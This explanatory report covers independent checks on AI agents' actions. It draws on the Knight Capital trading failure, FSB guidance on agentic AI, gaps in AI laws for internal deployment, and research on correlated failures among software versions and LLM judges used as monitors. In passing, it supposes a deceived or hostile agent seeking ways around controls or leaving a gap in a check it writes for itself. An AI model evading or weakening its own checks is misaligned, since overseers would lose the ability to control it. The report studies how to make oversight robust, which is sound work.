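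On 1 August, seven servers handled the new kind of order correctly. On the eighth, each such order switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal that the customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

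In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

Knight did have safeguards, and the SEC explains why each of them let the orders through.

| Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders before they reached SMARS | The fault arose later, inside SMARS |
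| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 had |
| A limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nothing connected the limit to the system that sent orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they had happened, raised no alarm, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
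| 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error, beginning at about 8.01 a.m. | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9.30 |

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

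An automatic limit would have reacted much faster. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, so they grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $7 million by then.

The rule already required a limit of this kind. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that the controls complied with it. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm corrected that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

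Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss the firm had already taken from the mistake, so the loss gave other brokers a far stronger reason to improve their controls.

Even so, the problem has persisted. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists failures that FINRA's examiners have found. Some firms raise a limit for the day without a procedure for lowering it again, or exempt certain kinds of order from the checks. Others take no part in setting their own financial limits and leave the decision to an exchange. FINRA objects to this because the firm no longer has direct and exclusive control, even though an exchange might seem a more independent owner of the check.

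### What carries over to AI agents

Knight checked orders while they were still correct. The accounts-payable company could make the same mistake by checking each invoice carefully and then passing the approved payments to a batch program that sends some of them twice. The check has to come after the last piece of software that can create, change or repeat an action. This is a good reason for the bank itself to redeem a single-use grant, because the bank would refuse the second payment wherever the fault arose.

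The case is also strong evidence that a company can't rely on people watching a screen to stop fast automated actions. Knight's staff saw the problem early and made it worse. An operator should set in advance the limit that will stop the system and connect it directly to the enforcement point.

FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which no trader can release, from soft blocks, which staff can release after a review. Soft blocks suit limits that are too crude to be final. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. A company could use the same arrangement for an agent's payments, with a hard block at an amount it would never legitimately pay.

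The comparison with AI agents has limits. Power Peg was old code that sent orders repeatedly, so the number of orders made the fault obvious, and the SEC suggests that simply comparing the orders entering and leaving SMARS could have caught it, while an agent deceived by a forged invoice makes a single plausible payment. Nobody at Knight was trying to evade the controls, but an agent that has been deceived or has hostile aims may look for a way around them.

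Stock orders are also unusually easy to check because they have a standard format, a market price to compare them with and a limited number of places they can be sent. Knight lost its own money, but if an agent wrongly refuses someone a benefit or a loan, the applicant bears the loss, so the operator has much less reason to pay for a good check.

### The Financial Stability Board and decisions before execution

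Financial regulators have begun to address AI agents directly. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, released nonbinding draft guidance for comment, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) describes the guidance's 12 practices, which cover topics including oversight by the board of directors, data quality, human oversight and cyber risk. They mostly concern how a bank manages its AI systems over their lifetime.

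AI agents make human oversight hard to practise. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the board's draft advice, which points banks towards using AI to monitor other AI.

More than 120 organisations and individuals responded to the FSB's consultation, including Visa, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase. Some of the smaller respondents wanted the guidance to cover individual AI actions. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* proposes requiring an "explicit institutional determination" before every consequential action that AI initiates or materially shapes. The determination would identify who is requesting the action and under what authority, which policies and facts apply, and what the institution has authorised. An outside reviewer should later be able to reconstruct the decision from the record.

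Like Ciappa, GOLDAi separates good behaviour from authority to act, so it doesn't accept AI monitors as a substitute for this determination. A person can make it only if she has the authority, the relevant evidence and enough time. GOLDAi cites as a precedent an FSB case study in which an agent proposes rules for detecting fraud and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. That case involves a modest number of rules that people can study without time pressure, so it doesn't show that the arrangement would work for thousands of payments.

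Erik P's response makes a similar proposal but concentrates on consent and liability. If a customer withdraws consent after an agent has started work, the agent may still act on the old permission, so the check should confirm at the moment of execution that consent is current and that a named party has accepted responsibility. An attached submission to an American standards agency would also tie an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its model, tools and settings, and any change to these would cancel the credentials. This would prevent an operator from having one model approved and running another, but the operator would have to renew the credentials whenever it replaced the model.

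Both respondents have something to gain. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent, and does not claim to have results comparing her design with others. Erik P has applied for patents on related systems.

The main resistance is to detailed rules. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep the guidance based on principles and not to let its practices and case studies become requirements. The request is reasonable insofar as an international body can't know which of a particular bank's actions need approval. But a bank could satisfy a general principle of human oversight by employing a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

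The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that higher-risk uses need more intensive oversight. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that new tools or prompts can change agents' actions and capabilities. Both warnings are reasons to be cautious about Salfeld-Nebgen's comparison between agents and licensed professionals.

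A trigger for approval is a check on a single action, so the final guidance partly meets what GOLDAi called for. But each firm still chooses its own triggers and approvers, which leaves the check with its control department. Binding requirements would have to come from national authorities. In the United States, the banking agencies revised their guidance on the risks of statistical models in April 2026, but GOLDAi notes that they excluded generative and agentic AI and planned to ask for more information first.

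### Laws that check the developer

The market access rule is unusual because it requires someone to check every order. Most laws written specifically for advanced AI instead place duties on the developer that don't concern individual payments, such as assessing a model's risks, publishing a safety policy and reporting serious incidents.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the main American and European measures, as they stood in January 2026, treat a model that a developer uses only within its own organisation.

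| Measure | Examples of the developer's duties | Treatment of internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Probably covered, but the detailed report on a model is due only when it goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
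| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to register | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Provide code, training data and model weights on request | The ban on releasing a model that doesn't comply has no effect if the developer never releases it |

Of these, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, comes closest to a check on single actions. The others could still reduce the number of bad actions, since a developer that has to look for dangerous behaviour may find and correct it. They could also help an operator judge how strict its own check needs to be.

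Regulators get most of their information from the developer. California and New York ask for summaries of risk assessments but not the test data behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries in either state's law. Because regulators have only these summaries, they know less about the developer's model than a broker knows about a hedge fund's orders.

The developer also has a large say in when it must report again. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, with further training and new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more. If the company treats each change as too small to matter, nothing requires a new disclosure until the next quarterly summary. The European code lists events that call for an updated report, such as access to additional tools, but it too relies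 on the developer's judgement of whether the change is material.

### Models that never reach the public

Developers often give internal models more freedom than they give the ones they sell. Kwon and Casper describe versions trained to comply with any request, and systems that can change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot normally can't do any of this on the developer's own computers.

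California and New York both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and neither requires a public transparency report until then. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so no such report would have been due. Both laws also require developers to assess the risks of using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". A model can move gradually from experiments to daily work without anyone deciding to deploy it.

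The federal bill would let the government demand a developer's code and model weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about. Customers, journalists and outside researchers draw attention to public models, but an internal model may remain unknown unless an employee reports it. New York's register lists the companies covered but not the systems they run internally.

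A model used only inside a company can still have effects outside it, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Internal models also help build later public ones, so their mistakes can reach customers long afterwards.

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and have access to live monitoring data. An evaluator based permanently at an AI developer could see models before release and notice changes between quarterly reports. But the evaluator would own a check on individual actions only if the developer's systems also blocked certain actions, such as giving an agent new permissions, until the evaluator approved them.

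Such an evaluator would matter more for internal use than for payments, because few other institutions could own the check on internal use. When a developer's agent changes the developer's own code, one company is the operator, owns the resource and employs the reviewers, and there is no equivalent of a bank to refuse the request. Kwon and Casper add that no single checkpoint can capture the combined risk when a system can call on other systems, alter the code they depend on and start training runs that change how later systems behave.

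A check could still cover some of the most important steps. If a developer rents its computers, for instance, the cloud provider could refuse to start a very large training run without signed approval from someone outside the research team. The provider would know how much computing the run needed but little about its purpose. This check also wouldn't apply to a developer with its own data centres.

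## Keeping the check independent of the system it checks

A developer that runs its agents in its own data centres may own the agents, the check on them and the computers that run both. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues against calling this arrangement governance.

The argument starts from the meaning of "governing", which, like refereeing or auditing, requires one party to judge another. A football team that officiates its own match has no referee, and a licence that drivers issue to themselves is not a licence. Sawaf answers the objection that a self-driving car still drives by arguing that a car can carry passengers whoever steers it, while judging requires a judge who is separate from whoever is being judged.

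Sawaf also argues that a system that evaluates its own conduct can't establish that the evaluation is sound, because whatever corrupts the conduct may corrupt the evaluation too. Even a flawless internal check couldn't give outsiders independent confirmation that it was flawless. Sawaf applies this argument to Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, in which the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides what to do about the results. The criticism extends to the EU AI Act, because regulators depend on what developers report to them.

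Sawaf's proposed remedy is a layer between the AI system and its users. It would receive every prompt before the system does, and every answer or action before it takes effect. Someone other than the operator would build and host the layer, governments would write its rules, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. Sawaf does not test the layer and leaves its technical design to a later paper.

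### What a shared owner can and can't spoil

If the accounts-payable company's own check stops a payment of 48,000 euros to a fraudster, the company keeps the money, whatever the check is called. Sawaf also concedes that self-evaluation can be reliable if the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's. That condition is hard to meet when a model grades its own behaviour, but much easier when a fixed rule compares the account number in the request with the one the supplier's bank has confirmed. The company owns both the rule and the agent, but if the agent misreads a letter, the rule still compares the account numbers correctly.

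When a company owns both an AI agent and the check on it, the check can protect the company from the agent, but it is a poor way to protect other people from the company. Sawaf gives the example of OpenAI's plan to let its models produce adult content for users who had verified their age. According to the single press report Sawaf relies on, safety staff warned about the plan but couldn't stop the company from going ahead. Sawaf presents the case only as an illustration, and it fits this claim, which is narrower than the claim that a company-owned check is incoherent.

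Sawaf lists courts, financial audits, bank supervision, drug approval and professional licensing as cases in which societies learned to separate the judge from the judged. In several of these, those being judged still do some of the work, but an outsider has authority over it. Drug companies run most of the trials that the US Food and Drug Administration reviews, and supervisors let many large banks estimate credit risk with their own models, subject to approval. These cases are good precedents for giving an outsider the final decision, but they don't show that the work done by those being judged is worthless.

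Sawaf reaches the stronger conclusion partly by using a pass-or-fail test. A framework passes only if it covers every threat, from a harmful chat reply to unauthorised action by an autonomous system. By that standard, a check that stopped nearly all fraudulent payments would fail because it did nothing about a chatbot's bad advice.

### Who would check the outside layer

Sawaf's layer would read everything and could block anything, so whoever ran it or broke into it would have great power over the users and the operator. A government that wrote its rules could use them to suppress criticism. If many operators used the same layer, one fault would affect them all at once.

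Sawaf would let people who don't trust the operator verify the layer's decisions. The requirement is sensible, but it leaves open who would do the verifying, who would pay them and what they could do if they found a fault. Adding another layer above the first would only raise the same questions.

The layer would also need the operator's cooperation. Sawaf says that everything passing between the system and its users would go through the layer, but the operator controls the connections. A law could require the operator to route everything through the layer, and inspectors could look for other routes. But Sawaf's complaint about the EU AI Act, that it reaches AI systems only through their developers, would then apply to the layer too.

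A safer arrangement divides the power to approve a payment. The supplier's bank confirms who owns the account, the warehouse confirms the delivery, and neither reads the agent's conversations. Each can stop a payment that fails its own test but can't approve one alone. But nobody sees the whole pattern when an agent spreads a fraud over several months, so the company still needs someone to review all the records together.

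### Six forms of dependence

Ownership is only one of the things that a check and an agent may share.

| What they share | Sign of dependence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The manager who wants the payments made can suspend the check | Give a veto to someone that manager doesn't control |
| Credentials or infrastructure | One login can change both the agent and the check | Use separate accounts, keys and machines |
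| The agent's account of the facts | The decision changes when the agent rewords the same request | Take the facts from attestations or outside records |
| Model ancestry | The judge misses the agent's errors more often than other errors | Use an unrelated model or, where possible, a fixed rule |
| Money | The checker loses income by refusing | Let a third party choose the checker and pay a fixed fee |
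| Author of the software | The agent wrote both the check and its tests | Have other people write the requirements and the tests |

Shared infrastructure is easy to overlook. A company may run the agent and the gateway on separate machines but rent both through one cloud account, so anyone with the account's administrator password controls both. The company should therefore list everyone who can change the check, including administrators of the systems it runs on.

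A human reviewer can also come to depend on the agent's account. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict first is no longer independent of the machine. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the verdict, and predicts that the order makes a measurable difference, but hasn't tested this.

Shared model ancestry is harder to detect than organisational ties because it doesn't appear on an organisation chart. Ghanem describes IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that requires people who verify software to be technically, managerially and financially independent of its developers. Two companies could meet all three requirements and still rent the same model. Even models from different vendors may have been trained on the same public text or built from the same base model.

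### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose the company uses two checks and releases a bad payment only if both miss it. For a given bad payment *x*, let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the chances that the first and second check miss it. If neither check influences the other on that payment, the chance that both miss it is *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*). Averaged over all the bad payments the company receives, this gives

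P(both miss) = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).

E[*a*] and E[*b*] are the two overall miss rates. The covariance Cov(*a*, *b*) is positive if the checks tend to miss the same payments, negative if they tend to miss different ones, and zero if they do neither.

Whether two checks tend to miss the same cases can matter more than how often each one misses. For example, two checks might each miss 5 per cent of bad payments, with most of those misses in the same small group of hard cases.

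| Type of bad payment | Share of bad payments | Missed by each check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.81% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.69% |

A company that multiplied 5 per cent by 5 per cent would expect both checks to miss 0.25 per cent of bad payments, or 25 out of 10,000. They actually miss 169. The second check is still useful, since one check alone would miss 500. But it misses about a third of the payments that get past the first check, because 82 per cent of those are hard ones. A third check of the same kind would reduce the 169 to 69, whereas multiplying the rates would predict about one.

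Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed this reasoning for *N-version programming*, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the results. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program. Let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input *x*. If two programmers are chosen at random, both their programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and the average over all inputs is

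E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which in the payment example is 1.44 per cent. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. The programmers can therefore work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts.

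Faulty versions can also outvote correct ones in a majority vote. If each judge gets a certain kind of case wrong 60 per cent of the time, and the judges err independently on such cases, a majority vote of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time, and adding judges raises that rate.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that using different methods can make checks less likely to fail together. Suppose the company's second check still misses 5 per cent overall, but its hard cases are a different 10 per cent of bad payments, which the first check rarely misses. Then 0.09 per cent of bad payments get past both checks, fewer than if the checks failed independently. A judge that reads letters for signs of fraud and a rule that compares account numbers might complement each other in this way.

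### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly. They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from one specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

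Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99 per cent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases, but this happened in 1,255, and in two of those eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two would be expected from their individual failure rates, so the shared failures weren't due to students at one university learning the same habits.

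Some of the mistakes were easy to make. To decide whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a line. Knight and Leveson attribute this error to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification.

The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they didn't claim that it never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

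Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The new experiment used the original specification, five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

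Writing the programs in different languages did little to make them fail on different inputs. Both programs failed at least once in 146 of the mixed-language pairs, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was also in geometry. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several vendors made this mistake.

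Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30 per cent. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, but multiplying their error rates as if they were unrelated would overstate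 the benefit.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

The problem may not shrink as models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may overlap more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

Goel and colleagues measured how much more the models agreed than their accuracy would predict. Simple agreement would have been misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of the questions by chance. They counted two wrong answers as agreement only to the extent that the models chose the same one, and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

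They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. A company that used a Qwen model to choose its agent could have picked the less accurate candidate.

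These results are correlations, and they come from test questions, so they don't show how often a judge would miss an agent's bad payment. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026. But a separate study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, so a company that relied on the vendors' names would probably have considered them independent.

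*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Anyone relying on the vote would have done better to use the best model alone, provided they knew which one that was.

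Where a fixed rule is possible, it is usually a better second check than another model. Ghanem points out that tools such as code analysers and proof checkers don't share a language model's assumptions about what looks normal. These tools cover only the faults that someone designed them to find, so they can't detect errors in the specification itself.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Judges can also fail together because they read the same document. One forged message about a supplier's new bank account can deceive three unrelated models, so *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) counts three judges that read the same document as one. The company would be better protected if one judge read the order, another read the delivery record and the third read the bank's confirmation.

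Counting votes discards which model cast each vote and which record it read. Suppose three models each judge a payment three times, reading a different one of three records each time, for nine votes in total. If the payment is bad and the delivery record is false, all three models approve when they read that record and refuse when they read the other two. If the payment is correct but two of the models are too cautious and refuse whatever they read, only the third model approves, once for each record. Both payments get three approvals, so any rule that counts votes equally must release both or block both.

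A rule that requires approvals based on at least two different records can block a bad payment and still release a good one. In Zanolini's tests on payment approval, counting the separate records behind approvals blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while counting votes blocked 7.4 per cent at the same level of safety. However, no rule that relied on language models alone held up in the worst case.

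A rule is safe if it never releases a bad payment, and usable if it never blocks a correct one. To check whether a rule can be both, the company lists the groups of judges that might wrongly approve a bad payment together, and separately the groups that might wrongly refuse a correct one together. Such a rule exists only if every pairing of a group from the first list with a group from the second leaves out at least one judge.

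If two such groups do include every judge, the rule cannot always distinguish a correct payment from a bad one. When the second group wrongly refuses a correct payment, only judges in the first group approve it. Those judges might also all wrongly approve a bad payment, which would produce exactly the same approvals.

If the condition holds, the company can block the payment when all the approving judges belong to one group that might wrongly approve together, and release it otherwise. In the example with nine judges, the three judges that read a false record overlap with the six over-cautious judges, so the two groups together include only seven judges and the condition holds. The condition fails if all three models can be over-cautious at once. Adding a fixed rule that checks the order can help, because a document's wording doesn't affect it.

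The rule is only as reliable as the company's lists. If a clerk has copied the new account number from the forged message into the supplier records, a judge that reads those records is still relying on the forgery. Two documents count as separate sources only if a single mistake or fraudster is unlikely to affect both.

### When the agent writes the check

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure doesn't show how much of the software that checks Claude was Claude's own work. But a company that uses an agent for most of its programming may well use that agent to write the software that checks it, unless someone decides otherwise.

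A hostile agent could leave itself a way around a check it writes, and an honest one could leave a similar gap by making the same wrong assumption in both the check and its tests. Suppose the company asks the accounts-payable agent to program the rule that payments above 20,000 euros need a second signature. The agent forgets about other currencies, so its program looks only at the number and lets through a payment of 19,000 pounds, which is worth more than 20,000 euros. The agent then writes tests that use only euros, and the program passes them all.

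Ghanem warns more generally that when the same process writes the code and the tests, the tests confirm that the code matches that process's assumptions, which may differ from what the organisation needs. Asking a second model to write the tests would help if those tests covered foreign currencies. But in experiments by Ron and colleagues, agents from different vendors often made the same mistake, which is a reason not to count on this.

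The people who own the requirement should write it down with examples, including awkward cases, before the agent starts. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's code should write the acceptance tests. The agent shouldn't be able to install changes to the check without someone else's approval. People can't examine everything an agent writes this closely, but the core of a check can be short enough for a careful programmer to read in full. In *CONTINUITY*, it is about 1,500 lines.

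### Companies that pay their own auditors

A checker can have separate staff, computers and models and still depend for its income on the company it checks. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Sawaf cites the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as a law that made auditors independent after earlier arrangements had failed, but gives no data on the law's effect.

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 did more than any other failure to bring about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about 25 million dollars for the audit and 27 million for other services. The act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. These changes reduced the auditor's conflict of interest but did not remove it, because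 the company still pays for the audit.

Research on whether fees for non-audit services corrupted auditors gave mixed results. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling client might not survive. Neither study could isolate the effect of being paid by the client, because all the companies in both studies paid their own auditors.

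*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the best experiment on auditor independence. It studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

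A firm that sells payment checks for AI agents has a similar incentive to please its customer. The customer notices every honest payment the check delays but may never learn of a fraud it missed. An insurer that covers fraud losses would be better placed to choose and pay the firm, because it would bear the cost of missed fraud. The insurer would care less about honest payments being blocked, so the contract would need to limit those errors too.

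### How to measure independence

A company can test whether two checks share a weakness by giving both the same set of payments that it knows to be bad, without letting either see the other's answers. It then compares how many payments both missed with how many their separate miss rates predict. With 200 bad payments and miss rates of 5 per cent, independent checks would both miss 0.5 payments per test on average, while the checks in the worked example would both miss about three. Independent checks would both miss three or more in only about 1.4 per cent of tests, so three shared misses would be good evidence of a shared weakness.

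The set has to contain easy and hard cases in realistic proportions, because a set of only easy cases would make the checks in the worked example look independent. Knight and Leveson note that the reason two programs fail on the same input doesn't matter to the system's user. It does matter to someone repairing the system, who can't learn the reason from a count of joint failures. When Nogueira and colleagues examined the faulty code by hand, they found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

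Ghanem proposes a related measure for an agent and its judge, which is the judge's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors from other sources. If the judge misses 12 of 100 errors by the agent and 4 of 100 errors planted by people, the ratio is 3. A ratio near 1 suggests independence. A high ratio may only mean that the agent's errors are harder to spot, so it would be wise to give both sets to an unrelated judge as well. If that judge's ratio is also 3, shared ancestry probably isn't the cause.

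Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes and separating the results by kind of error. The test cases should stay secret and change regularly, because an adversary who learned them could prepare for them. Ghanem's paper reports no measurements of its own, and the organisation still has to decide what ratio is acceptable.

Testing whether two checks fail independently becomes impractical when both are very reliable. If each misses one bad payment in 1,000 and they fail independently, both will miss one in a million, and the company would need several million known bad payments to confirm that rate. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, also concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates for software of this kind. A company that claims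 such a rate for its combined checks is assuming independence and should say so when it reports the figure.
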